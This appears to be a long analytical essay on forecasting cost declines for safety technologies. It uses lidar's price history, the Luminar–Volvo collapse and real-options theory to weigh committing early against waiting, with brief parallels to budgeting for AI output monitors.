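The price of a given level of performance can fall at very different rates, even on similar tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which uses what it describes as the largest dataset so far on the price of running benchmarks, also found that this price had fallen remarkably fast. But the earlier research it reviews includes estimates for two mathematics tests on which the cost of a correct answer fell by factors of 24.5 and 3.23 a year. A developer who wants to know what an AI check will cost should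 therefore test models on that kind of check rather than borrow a rate from a famous benchmark.

Part of the fall in prices may reflect competition. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* compares all models with those that anyone can download and run. Prices for downloadable models fell much less, and more evenly across levels of performance. Many companies can offer the same downloadable model, so its price should stay fairly close to the cost of running it. A company that owns a popular closed model can charge more until a rival catches up, and then has to cut its price. It can give up that extra profit only once, so the trend for downloadable models is probably the better guide to how fast the underlying cost is falling.

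Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of a token, the small piece of text by which AI companies bill for their models' work, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell more slowly within a class of models. They halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, or by about 47% and 36% a year. A 600-fold fall over six years would require prices to halve about every eight months. Part of that fall therefore probably comes from customers moving from expensive early models to today's cheap ones, and Hesai's average price has the same problem.

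Du's rates are far below Epoch AI's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because economy models in 2026 are much better than those in 2023. A buyer who needs only 2023-level performance can switch to a smaller model and save more than the fall in token prices suggests, while one who always buys the newest economy model gets better quality instead of the extra savings.

A customer who needs the best model available may not save anything. Gundlach and colleagues observe that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves but a model uses five times as many tokens, the task costs two and a half times as much.

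Both trends can apply to safety checks, depending on how difficult the check is. A program that looks for passwords in a model's output needs roughly the same ability every year, so its price should follow the steep declines Epoch AI measured. The cost of a monitor that has to keep up with the newest models will follow the price of the best models, which may rise. A company that assumes steep declines when budgeting for such a monitor could run out of money for it when the monitor matters most.

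### Making a forecast the developer can use

A developer should first identify what drives the cost. For a manufactured part, that is usually cumulative production across the whole industry. For an AI check, it is the price of the ability that the check requires. Engineering time doesn't fall in the same way as industry production grows. For example, a carmaker doesn't need less time to adapt its software to lidar when another carmaker buys more sensors.

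The next step is to fit the trend to the supplier's costs or, if the supplier won't share them, to the price of one unchanged model. Refitting it to only the recent data is a useful check, which for Hesai would have revealed the drop in the learning rate from 36% to 20%.

Planners need a range of likely costs as well as a single forecast, and Farmer and Lafond's method can supply that range. For a sensor that adds $1,000 to the cost of a car and has been getting 25% cheaper each year for ten years, the middle forecast is $422 after three years and $178 after six. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve quickly tend to improve more erratically, and their figures suggest a volatility K of about 0.24 for a product like this. With the correction for shocks that reinforce one another, the cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between $230 and $760 after three years,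 and between $70 and $470 after six.

Suppose the carmaker can afford the sensor only once it costs less than $500. In the middle forecast, its cost falls below that within three years, but the range implies nearly a 40% chance that it will still cost more than $500 then. So the company needs enough money to survive that outcome, or a way to sell the car without the sensor.

Forecasters should also name the buyers their forecast depends on. A carmaker that orders 100,000 lidars a year from Hesai would account for about 4% of the company's current shipments. If those orders came on top of Hesai's present sales for three years, and the recent learning rate held, they would lower the price by less than 1%. The price depends mainly on how many lidars other carmakers buy, many of them Chinese. The carmaker should therefore watch their sales targets at least as closely as its own, and it will benefit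 from their purchases whether or not it commits early.

If nobody else wants a part, the developer's own orders would have to bring its cost down. Doubling cumulative production from 1,000 to 2,000 units is easy, but three more doublings bring the total to 16,000, and a company that sells 2,000 cars a year would need another seven years to get there. AI developers benefit from the whole industry's spending to make ordinary computing cheaper, but they can't expect the same help with a safety method that no other company uses.

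## Committing now, waiting or keeping the option open

A developer should commit to the safer design now if the premium it would pay in the early years is less than what it would lose by starting with the cheap design and switching later. Those losses are the harm the cheap design is likely to do, the cost of retrofits, and the cost of switching the factory, software and suppliers. The premium in later years doesn't affect the comparison, because the developer pays it either way.

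### Two years of waiting, in dollars

Suppose a firm sells 10,000 units a year for five years. In the first year the safer design adds $10,000 to the cost of each unit, and this premium falls by 30% a year, to $7,000, $4,900, $3,430 and finally $2,401. Ignoring interest, committing now adds $277 million in costs over five years. If the firm starts with the cheap design and switches after two years, it saves the first $170 million and pays the remaining $107 million.

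By then customers own 20,000 units without the safer part. Retrofitting them at $5,000 each costs $100 million, which leaves $70 million of the saving. Waiting therefore wins only if the switching costs and the expected harm come to less than $70 million. (With interest at 10% a year, the limit rises to about $81 million in today's money, because the firm pays for the retrofits later.)

One bad accident could use up that margin. A 7% chance of an accident that costs $1 billion is an expected loss of $70 million. But a firm with $200 million can't pay $1 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $14 million, and waiting may still look attractive to it. The victims bear most of the rest, and a regulator should expect some firms to leave that part out of their calculations.

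The forecast matters too. This table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster fall in the premium, in millions of dollars.

| Yearly fall in the premium | Commit now, all five years | Saved by waiting two years | Premium in years three to five | Saving left after retrofits at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 410 | 190 | 220 | 90 |
| 30% | 277 | 170 | 107 | 70 |
| 50% | 194 | 150 | 44 | 50 |

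The saving from waiting doesn't change much with the rate of decline, because most of it comes from the first year's premium, which the firm already knows. But the total premium over the last three years is five times as large in the slowest case as in the fastest. When to switch therefore depends mostly on the early premium, and whether to switch at all depends on the later price. If the safer part prevents $4,000 of harm per unit, it is worth fitting from the third year when the premium falls by 50% a year and from the fourth when it falls by 30%. At 10%, the premium is still $6,561 in the fifth year, so by this comparison the firm should not fit the part in any of the five years.

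The last column looks odd because it gives the firm more room to wait when the price falls slowly. This happens because the retrofit cost is fixed at $5,000 in every case. If most of the premium is the price of the part, a $5,000 retrofit is impossible in the slowest case, where the part still costs $8,100 in the third year. In the 30% case, $5,000 covers the part and leaves $100 for labour. If the retrofit cost is instead set to the third-year price of the part plus $100 in each case, the column becomes $26 million, $70 million and $98 million, and waiting looks best when the price falls fastest.

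Labour would surely cost more than $100. At $2,000 a unit, the margin left to cover switching costs and harm falls to $32 million in the 30% case. In the 10% case, waiting loses $12 million even if the cheap design causes no harm. A firm that plans to add the safer part later should get a realistic quote for the retrofit before it sells the first unit.

### What a firm can learn by waiting

These calculations treat the rate of decline as known, but forecasts of it have wide uncertainty ranges. A firm that waits also learns how fast the price is falling before it spends the money. Economists call the value of being able to decide later *option value*.

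Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. With interest at 10%, building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

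If the price rises, the firm that waited is about $27 worse off, because the year's sales it lost were worth more than the benefit of paying for the factory later. If the price falls, it has avoided a loss of $200. On average, waiting gains the firm $86, which is the value of the flexibility. Under the usual business-school rule, the firm would build the factory at any cost up to $1,100, but a firm that can wait should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642.

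Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed this reasoning into a general theory, often called *real options* because it treats a chance to invest like an option to buy shares. The theory also applies to the safety premium. Suppose the firm in the example doesn't know whether the premium will fall by 10% or 50% a year, and considers both equally likely. The part prevents $4,000 of harm per unit, and the firm won't retrofit old units. If the firm commits now to fitting the part from the third year, whatever the price, it gains $76 million in the fast case and loses $100 million in the slow one, an average loss of about $12 million. If it checks the price in the third year and fits the part only in the fast case, it gains $38 million on average. Both plans start in the third year, so the $50 million difference comes entirely from deciding after seeing the price.

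Waiting is valuable only if the money invested would be hard to get back. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which is useful only for making steel and loses its resale value when demand for steel falls. Hiring and training workers is partly irreversible too. A carmaker may be able to resell unused lidars at a discount, but it can't resell a roof moulded around them or a year of software work for one model.

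The firm also has to learn something while it waits. It can follow the price of lidar without buying any, but it won't find out whether its own software makes good use of the sensor until it tries.

Models of technology choice mostly support waiting as well. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) studies a firm that can't reverse its choice and doesn't know when better versions will arrive or how much better they will be. It concludes that the firm should adopt more slowly than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests, but that a firm able to switch several times could use the simple comparison for every switch except the last. According to *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos, 2015), Ulrich Doraszelski later found an error in the 1998 paper and showed that the option to wait should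 delay adoption.

Early adoption can still make sense when better versions are on the way. *Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a firm that learns from adopting today's version and so gets more out of the next one. Depending on the circumstances, the firm may do best to buy every version, skip one, or wait for a new version and then buy the old one. For a carmaker, the equivalent of this learning would be software and engineers that carry over from one generation of lidar to the next. If they don't carry over, the argument for starting early is much weaker.

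Whether a firm should wait also depends on how often it can buy. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) gives a three-period example. The buyer's present technology is worth 1 a period, and a new one worth 2.8 a period costs 3 today. A free version worth 2 a period arrives in the second period, and a free version worth 3 arrives in the third. A buyer who can buy only once should buy today, which yields 5.4 after the purchase price, compared with 5 from waiting. A buyer who can upgrade repeatedly should wait and take both free versions, which yields 6, compared with 5.6 from buying today and upgrading later.

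A car's sensors are close to a single purchase, because the carmaker keeps the same ones for the life of a model. An AI developer is closer to a repeat buyer, because it can replace a monitoring program every few months. Smith and Ulu show that a repeat buyer should always take a technology that pays for itself immediately. If the harm a monitor will prevent before it is next replaced is worth more than the monitor costs, the developer should buy it now, even if a much cheaper one is coming.

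### Harm that nobody can undo

Selling the cheap design can be irreversible as well, because a firm can't undo a death by switching designs afterwards. Environmental economists studied this problem before business economists did. A government that builds a dam can't restore the valley, so it may be better to wait until people know what the valley is worth. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this older idea relates to Dixit and Pindyck's.

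When the cheap design can do permanent damage, flexibility is a reason to start with the safer one. Suppose, as before, that the premium falls by 30% a year, and that there is a 10% chance the cheap design has a hidden fault that would do $2 billion of harm in its first two years. Otherwise it is as safe as the expensive design. If the firm starts cheap and adds the safer part only when the fault appears, its expected cost is $221 million, including the harm, the retrofits at $5,000 each and the later premium. Fitting the safer part for all five years costs $277 million, so starting cheap seems the better of these two options.

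The firm can also fit the safer part for two years and drop it if the cheap design turns out to be sound. That plan costs $181 million on average, the least of the three. Dropping the part may upset customers. But even if the firm paid all 20,000 early buyers the $1,900 that Volvo is paying in Norway, the average cost would be $215 million, still slightly less than starting with the cheap design.

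The plan works only if the firm can test the cheap design without relying on it. A carmaker can run camera-only software in the background while the lidar system helps drive the car, and compare their decisions. It will learn less about very rare faults, because two years of driving may not be enough to reveal them.

Lock-in is another reason to start with the safer design. Cabral and Dezső (2004), in *Technology Adoption with Multiple Alternative Designs and the Option to Wait*, model newcomers choosing between rival designs that improve over time. They choose the leading design immediately, although waiting would generally be more efficient. So if the cheap design gets ahead first, each newcomer could add to its lead. Engineers' skills can also lock in a design. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this research, describes a model in which each generation of technology needs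 its own skills. A team that has spent years estimating distances from camera images would no longer be able to use some of its skills if it switched to lidar.

Rivals also reduce the value of waiting. In Pindyck's example, a firm can't wait because a competitor is about to enter a market big enough for only one of them. Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos find that a monopolist may do well to skip a version or wait, but a firm with a rival always does better to adopt each version as it arrives. Their result applies less well to safety, because in their model a newer technology lets the firm sell more. If customers won't pay for a safer car, the same competition pushes the firm to ship the cheaper one sooner.

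Being first is risky even when customers want the safer product. Lyneis (1993), in *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion*, says that an early leader may set the standard and bring its costs down before its competitors do. But if the market isn't ready, sales grow slowly, and a rival can overtake the leader with the next generation just as customers become interested. A developer that commits early needs some evidence that people will buy the product at its current price.

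### When everyone waits for the price to fall

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that people often mistake a sensible delay for slowness. In the essay, republished as *On technological expectations* (1983), he wrote that firms decide whether to adopt an innovation partly by what they expect to come next. Waiting can look irrational to someone who expects no further change but make sense to a buyer who expects a better version soon. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for this idea in firms' decisions.

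A supplier that promises a better or cheaper product can hurt its current sales. David explains in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that when suppliers innovate faster, buyers expect new equipment to become obsolete sooner, so they may put off buying it. For example, if a lidar company announces a half-price model for next year, carmakers have a reason not to order this year's model.

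If the price falls only as production grows, such delays also slow its decline. Suppose a supplier has made 10,000 sensors, its learning rate is 20%, and five carmakers are each considering an order for 10,000. If all five order, cumulative production rises to 60,000 and the cost falls by 44%. If only one orders, the cost falls by 20%. Each carmaker would prefer to order after the other four, but if they all wait, the cost doesn't fall.

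A carmaker that buys only a small share of an industry's output can wait without holding back the cost decline it forecast, but the only buyer of an unusual safety technology can't. A group of buyers could avoid this problem by ordering together, if competition law allows it.

Governments can unintentionally encourage firms to wait. David points out that research subsidies may eventually spread a technology more widely but slow its early adoption, because a firm gains less from adopting early if it expects all its competitors to follow soon. Delaying technical standards leaves room for more innovation, but the market may settle on a standard anyway, possibly a poor one. Pindyck argues that a government trying to encourage investment may achieve more through stable and credible policy than through tax incentives. For a safer car part, that suggests setting a date for a legal requirement and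 keeping to it, so that firms have one less reason to wait.

### Paying a little to keep the choice open

A developer that doesn't want to commit yet can design the cheap product so that the safer part can be added later. In a car, this means including mounts, wiring, spare computing power and software that can accept distances from more than one kind of sensor. Suppose these preparations cost $300 a unit and reduce the labour cost of a later retrofit from $2,000 to $500 a unit. For 20,000 units, the firm pays $6 million now and saves $30 million if it retrofits them. The preparations are worth the money if the chance of a retrofit is above 20%.

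The engineers have to guess correctly what the later part will need. A mount for this year's lidar may not fit the next one, and the computer may be too slow, as Tesla found with many of the cars it had sold as ready for full self-driving. Mounts and wiring also don't make the car any safer until the firm installs the part, so they are no substitute for it if the cheap design may be killing people in the meantime.

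Another possibility is to put the safer part on a small fleet. Fitting it to 500 units a year costs $8.5 million over the first two years of the example, compared with $170 million to fit it to every unit. The saving on software development would be much smaller. Such a project will usually lose money if judged by its own sales. Smit and Ankum, two finance researchers, argue that the value of a pilot project comes mainly from the option to expand it later, which an ordinary forecast of its income leaves out.

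A small fleet can show whether the part arrives on time, survives the winter and detects things that the cameras miss, but not much about whether it prevents deaths. At 12,000 miles a year each, 500 cars in the first year and 1,000 in the second would cover 18 million miles. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the firm would expect about 0.2 deaths in the fleet even if the part made no difference.

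The firm can also limit the cheap design to less dangerous uses, such as slow driving in daylight. If this reduces sales by 1,000 a year at a profit of $4,000 each, the firm loses $8 million over two years, and the restriction is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by more than that. Drivers may ignore a warning in the manual, so the firm should count the reduction in harm only if the software won't operate at night.

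AI developers have similar choices. A developer that can't yet afford to monitor every request can still build its product so that a monitor can later read every output and stop an action. If monitoring every request adds 20% to computing costs, monitoring 5% of them adds 1%. That may be enough to measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, but the other 95% of requests remain unprotected. The developer could instead monitor all the requests it considers dangerous, but it would learn less about the rest.

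### Deciding in advance when to stop

Both bets need stopping rules. A firm that has paid for the safer design can keep spending on it long after the reasons for choosing it no longer hold, and a firm that is waiting can keep waiting after it can afford the part. Writing down the conditions for stopping helps if the firm does it at the start, before anyone's job depends on the answer. The firm in the example might use the following conditions.

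| Milestone | If the firm committed early, drop or scale back the safer part when... | If the firm is waiting, switch to the safer part when... |
|---|---|---|
| Price | the supplier's quote for the third year is still above $7,000 | a firm quote is below the harm and retrofit costs it would avoid per unit |
| Volume | other buyers cancel and the supplier depends mainly on this firm | the supplier can deliver 10,000 a year and has other large customers |
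| Safety evidence | after 18 months the product still makes no use of the part, or tests find no hazard that the cheap design misses | accidents or near misses exceed the number the firm assumed when it chose to wait |
| Cash left | reserves can't cover next year's premium at today's price | reserves are approaching the $100 million it would need for retrofits |

The price limit has to allow for ordinary forecasting errors. The middle forecast for the third year is $4,900, and if the firm gives up whenever the price is above that, it will abandon a sound bet about half the time. With a limit of $7,000, the firm would give up only if the price had not fallen since the second year, which would be much stronger evidence that the forecast was wrong.

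A shortage of cash can ruin either plan even when every other milestone looks good. A firm that commits early has to pay $170 million in the first two years, and lower prices in years four and five won't help if it has gone bankrupt by then. A firm that waits has effectively promised its early customers a $100 million retrofit, and if it spends that money on something else, it loses the option it is waiting to use.

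Price and volume are the easiest milestones to check, but they aren't always the most important. For Volvo, a deadline for working lidar software would have been more useful than a price target. A firm may also find that it no longer needs to fund all the development itself. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, stopped developing its own lidar in 2024, partly because other companies' lidars were getting cheaper faster than it had expected.

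Falling prices are a good reason to wait at first, but a weaker one each year. In the example, waiting from the first year to the second lowers the premium by $3,000 a unit. Waiting from the fifth year to the sixth lowers it by only $720, while the harm from selling a unit without the part stays the same. A company that is still waiting in year five, and says it is waiting for next year's lower price, probably has some other reason.

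Another bad sign is a target price that drops whenever the market reaches it. If managers said in the first year that they would fit the part at $5,000 but want $3,000 in the third, they should be able to say what they have learned about the part's benefits that justifies the change. The company's spending also helps show whether it plans to switch. If it has removed the mounts to save $300 a unit and nobody is recording the accidents the safer part would have prevented, it probably doesn't. A company that means to fit the part in two years will already be paying engineers to write the software for it.

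## Lidar and the bet on falling sensor prices

A top-of-the-range lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2009, and a carmaker can now buy a small one for about $200. Companies that bet on this decline were right, but several lost money anyway because they had also bet on a particular supplier, customer or type of lidar.

### What each sensor measures

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so a car needs them to read traffic lights and road signs, but their pictures get worse in darkness and glare. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* reports an August 2026 talk by Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive. Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera picked up almost nothing while the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Dirt is also a problem, and a single leaf on a lens can stop a robot.

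Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. It works in the dark and through fog, rain and snow, and it measures speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency, but its picture is much coarser than a camera's. Waymo (2017) said that ordinary car radars have a narrow field of view and typically track only moving cars ahead, so it had made its own radar more sensitive to pedestrians and cyclists.

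Lidar measures distances precisely enough to build a three-dimensional picture, which lets a car distinguish a pedestrian from a poster of one. It can't detect whether a traffic light is red or green, and bad weather and shiny surfaces can interfere with it. Waymo redesigned its latest lidar partly to work better in heavy road spray and to avoid distorted readings near highly reflective signs.

Dolgov argues that these sensors are "not backups to each other", because Waymo's software combines them into one view that is better than any of them could provide alone. He accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for a car that only has to drive about as well as a person. But he expects camera-only systems to stop improving before they are good enough for a driverless car that has to be much safer than a person. Whether he is right does not depend on the price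 of lidar.

### From $75,000 to $200

A single lidar cost $75,000 in 2009, John Krafcik said when he was Waymo's chief executive, according to IndustryWeek. Waymo said that this was more than the price of the car carrying it. The company first bought lidars from Velodyne and began making its own in December 2015, according to The Drive's *Google’s Self-Driving Car Arm Waymo Cuts Lidar Prices by 90 Percent*. By early 2017 Waymo said it had cut the cost by more than 90% through design alone, which implies less than $7,500 a unit.

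Velodyne also cut the price of a smaller model, the VLP-16, from around $8,000 in 2016 to about $4,000 in January 2018, according to The Drive's *Velodyne Just Cut the Price of Its Most Popular Lidar Sensor*. Velodyne credited a new factory. Its own announcement, *VLP-16 price accelerates autonomy and safety system adoption, opens new markets*, described the cut as "up to 50 percent", so some customers may have saved less than half.

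The next big fall in lidar prices came from the Chinese company Hesai. It began developing a $500 lidar in 2022 and had trouble making it any cheaper until it started producing its own lasers and receivers, as its chief executive explained in KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*. This led to the ATX, which Hesai priced at under $200, half the price of its earlier AT128, according to The Star's *China's Hesai to halve lidar prices next year* (2024).

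*出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (董, 2026; roughly, "After soaring shipments, the lidar industry faces its big test") puts Hesai's average price for the second quarter of 2026 at RMB 1,297, or about $190. The earlier figure of RMB 1,370 was higher because it included some robot joints.

| Date | Price of one lidar | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Over $75,000 | Top-of-the-range unit | A buyer's recollection |
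| 2016 | About $8,000 | Velodyne VLP-16 | Retail price |
| Early 2017 | Under $7,500 | Waymo's own lidar | Waymo's claim of a cut of more than 90% |
| January 2018 | About $4,000 | Velodyne VLP-16 | Retail price after the cut |
| Late 2024 | About $400 | Hesai AT128 | Hesai's comparison with the ATX |
| 2025 | Under $200 | Hesai ATX | Price announced by Hesai |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $190 | Average of all Hesai lidars | Company accounts |

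The price fell from $75,000 to $200 in 16 years, an average of about 31% a year, but the products are very different. Velodyne's top model had four times as many lasers as the VLP-16. Both scanned all the way round the car, while the ATX covers only the view ahead. A carmaker that wants lidar on every side has to buy several sensors, as Li Auto does for its L9 Livis, which has four. The cost per car has therefore fallen less than the cost per sensor.

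Outside estimates are less reliable than these figures. Waymo says its newest system costs much less than the last one but gives no dollar price. Electrek reports hearing that the system and car together will soon cost about $60,000, but names no source. In China, *小鹏机器人IRON不使用激光雷达，采取纯视觉方案* (roughly, "XPeng's IRON robot drops lidar for a vision-only approach"; 何 and 焦, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank CICC that a three-dimensional lidar would cost about RMB 2,560 in 2026 and an ordinary camera RMB 810. The lidar estimate is about twice Hesai's average price. CICC may have meant a more expensive kind, but a carmaker that relied on its estimate could easily reject a sensor it can afford.

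### Waymo paid early, and others helped

Waymo could afford to start with expensive lidar because its fleet was small. In 2016 it arranged with Fiat Chrysler to build 100 minivans. Fitting each with one $75,000 lidar would have cost $7.5 million, which is not much for a company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. A carmaker fitting the same lidar to 100,000 cars a year would have spent $7.5 billion a year.

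A robotaxi operator can also recover the cost of sensors from years of fares. Electrek estimates that a cheaper rival has a cost advantage of roughly $20,000 a car, which comes to 10 cents a mile if a robotaxi drives 200,000 paid miles. Someone buying a family car would have to pay the $20,000 upfront.

Waymo lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its current, sixth-generation hardware, compared with 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars on the fifth generation. It could use fewer cameras because the new ones have a much higher resolution. It removed only one lidar, so any large saving on lidar must come mainly from cheaper units.

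Part of that saving came from other companies' sales. Waymo says its new lidar benefits from five years of falling costs across the industry, especially as affordable lidar has spread to consumer cars. Waymo also benefits from cheaper radar chips. Because it designs its own lidar, it presumably gains from cheaper lasers, detectors and other parts that lidar makers have in common, though it doesn't say which.

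Waymo's own orders are too small to have had much effect on the industry's prices. Its factory near Phoenix is working towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year. In *激光雷达半年考“交卷”* (roughly, "Lidar makers hand in their half-year exam"), 刘 (2026) reports that carmakers installed about 2.75 million lidars in China in 2025. Even 20,000 Waymo vehicles would need only 80,000, about 3% of that total.

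By contrast, Waymo credits its own design work for the earlier 90% fall, which came years before lidar was common in ordinary cars. But a competitor starting today can buy cheap lidar without having paid for that work. Waymo's lasting advantage from committing early is its experience, including nearly 200 million driverless miles by the time it introduced the new system.

In the August talk, Dolgov warned against rejecting lidar because of today's price, which he called "a number that has a fairly short shelf life". Lidar's price history supports him. But halving the price again would save only about $100 a sensor, and the work of mounting the sensor, keeping it clean and aligned, and writing its software will make up a growing share of lidar's added cost.

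### Who lost money as prices fell

Mobileye (2024) lost its bet on a more advanced kind of lidar, called *frequency-modulated continuous-wave* lidar. This kind sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency instead of separate pulses, and it can measure speed as well as distance. In September 2024 Mobileye ended the project, which had about 100 staff and would cost about $60 million that year. It cited the falling price of other companies' pulsed lidars, progress in its camera software, and a clearer idea of how well its own radar would perform.

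Mobileye could benefit from the cheaper lidars by buying them. The $60 million would have paid for 300,000 ATX units at $200 each. The company said the decision affected no customer's product, so its loss was limited to what it had already spent on development.

Luminar, the American company that supplied Volvo, lost much more. It used a laser wavelength of 1,550 nanometres to get a longer range, while most of its competitors used 905. Cheap silicon detectors don't respond to that wavelength, so Luminar needed more expensive ones. Higher sales might have brought its costs down.

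heise's *Lidar manufacturer Luminar loses Volvo as a customer, slides into insolvency* sets out the company's history as it emerged from the bankruptcy case. Luminar won its contract with Volvo in 2020, and Volvo wanted proof that it could supply more than 100,000 lidars a year from 2024. Luminar spent $200 million on the partnership, including $52 million on a factory in Mexico. In early 2022 Volvo indicated that it would need 1.1 million lidars, but it went on to buy fewer than 10,000. Spread over 1.1 million units, the $200 million would have come to about $180 each. On the units Volvo actually bought, it came to more than $20,000 each.

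Luminar began series production of its lidar for Volvo's EX90 in April 2024. Tesla was Luminar's largest customer in the first quarter of that year, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Eventful Times for Luminar Technologies*, although the cars Tesla sells have no lidar. In September 2025, Volvo decided to make the sensor optional and leave it out of future models, and it ended its contract with Luminar that autumn.

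Each company blamed the other. Volvo said that lidars were in short supply, that it wanted to reduce its supply-chain risk, and that Luminar had failed to meet its contractual obligations. Luminar said Volvo had broken the contract and caused it "significant damages". *Volvo Bet Big On A Lidar Company* (Stumpf, 2025) reports both positions, along with accounts showing that Luminar was already financially weak. In 2025 Luminar had taken in $18.8 million and spent $26.8 million on the products and services it sold. It had $429 million of debt and about $72 million in cash and securities, which would run out by early 2026.

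A shortage of lidars doesn't explain much if Volvo bought fewer than 10,000 from a supplier it had asked to prepare for 100,000 a year. Still, Volvo had good reason to worry about depending on a company that was about to run out of money, even if Volvo's small orders were a large part of the cause. Volvo's lidar software also never arrived, so more sensors would not have helped its customers much.

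Luminar filed for bankruptcy on 15 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Volvo Supplier Luminar Files Bankruptcy After Dispute*, 2025). Its lidar business sold for $33 million, about a sixth of what the company had spent on the Volvo partnership, and its chip subsidiary sold for $110 million, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advised some of the lenders.

Heise reports an analysis that gives three causes for Luminar's bankruptcy. First, several carmakers failed to integrate lidar into their cars, so the market was much smaller than Luminar had expected. Polestar, Volvo's sister brand, planned to offer Luminar's lidar as an option, for example, but its software couldn't process the data. Second, Luminar never sold in large volumes, so it lost money on every unit. Third, Chinese suppliers kept pushing prices down.

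Falling prices therefore hurt Luminar. Hesai shipped 1.62 million lidars in 2025, so every two or three days it shipped as many as Volvo bought from Luminar in total. Hesai could lower its prices by spreading its factory and development costs over those sales, and Luminar had to compete with those prices while its own costs stayed high.

### Mass-market cars in China

About 24% of new Chinese electric cars and plug-in hybrids had lidar in late 2024. Hesai designed the ATX for cheaper models, priced below RMB 150,000 (about $20,000). TechNode's *Chinese auto startup Hesai to supply 1.5 million lidar units* (2024) reports that Hesai announced an exclusive contract in December 2024 with the carmaker Changan, which expected to need 1.5 million lidars for more than ten models over the next few years. That is about three times as many as Hesai shipped in 2024. The low price made the order possible,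 and such large volumes helped Hesai keep it low.

By early 2026, all ten of China's largest carmakers had chosen Hesai lidar for at least one model, according to Hesai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026) counts more than 1.3 million lidars installed in Chinese passenger cars in the first four months of 2026. Hesai supplied 35% of them, to brands including Li Auto, Zeekr and Geely Galaxy. Huawei supplied another 30.5%, mainly to brands it works with, such as Aito and Avatr. Gasgoo's *Hesai Robot Power Module Shipments Exceed 35,000 Sets* (2026) reports that Hesai has more recently won projects with Wuling and Chery, which sell cheaper cars in large numbers.

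刘 reports an industry view that a supplier's market share depends largely on how well its partners' cars sell, and less on how good its lidar is. For example, Huawei has gained from Aito's success. Luminar similarly depended on Volvo, but was unlucky with its partner.

Suppliers are under heavy price pressure. RoboSense, another Chinese lidar maker, sold 170% more units in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its revenue rose only 30% and it lost RMB 160 million. 董 quotes Zhang Ruifeng, who heads an electric-car industry alliance, warning that when prices fall too early, suppliers cut quality control and testing first. One car brand recently recalled cars because a manufacturing fault at its supplier may have damaged a power chip in the lidar, which could switch off driver assistance. Nobody has shown that low prices caused this fault, but a carmaker that pays for lidar as a safety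 measure should check whether a cheaper unit is as reliable as the one it replaces.

XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker, removed lidar from its cars and has repeatedly denied rumours that it will bring lidar back. Yuan Tingting, who runs its robotaxi business, wrote in 2025 that dropping lidar simplified the computing so much that the system's response time fell by almost half. 何 and 焦 report similar reasons for leaving lidar out of the company's humanoid robot. People familiar with the project mention lidar's price, repeated conflicts between data from different sensors, and the work of aligning the sensors on every robot. Small errors in position are manageable on one demonstration robot but cause a lot of trouble on a production line.

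A lower lidar price would do little about XPeng's other objections. The company also believes that it can improve its models faster by training them on camera data alone. These are the company's own reasons, and a faster response doesn't by itself show that the car is safer without lidar. They do show that a sensor can remain expensive to use after it has become cheap to buy. (KrASIA also lists the internet company Baidu among those moving away from lidar, but Hesai's results for 2025 include new orders from Baidu's robotaxi service.)

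Safety rules did little directly to spread lidar. Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) explains that China's draft standard for autonomous driving systems did not mention lidar, despite a rumour in June 2026 that China would require it on the most automated cars. The draft set performance requirements, such as detecting objects up to nine metres to either side and further ahead at higher speeds, and let carmakers choose the sensors. The government released the standard in August, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

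A separate standard for driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Chinese carmakers were already fitting millions of lidars a year before the government issued either standard. The new rules could still help lidar makers if camera-only cars have trouble passing the tests, but a supplier counting on a legal requirement to create its market would have been wrong.

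Competition between carmakers probably mattered more. 刘 notes that the safety guarantees Chinese carmakers offer with driver assistance mostly cover models with lidar and other sensors. The finance chief of Seyond, a lidar maker, says the debate over whether cars need lidar has been fading since late 2025. Seyond has an interest in that being true, and XPeng evidently disagrees.

### Price, supplier and variant

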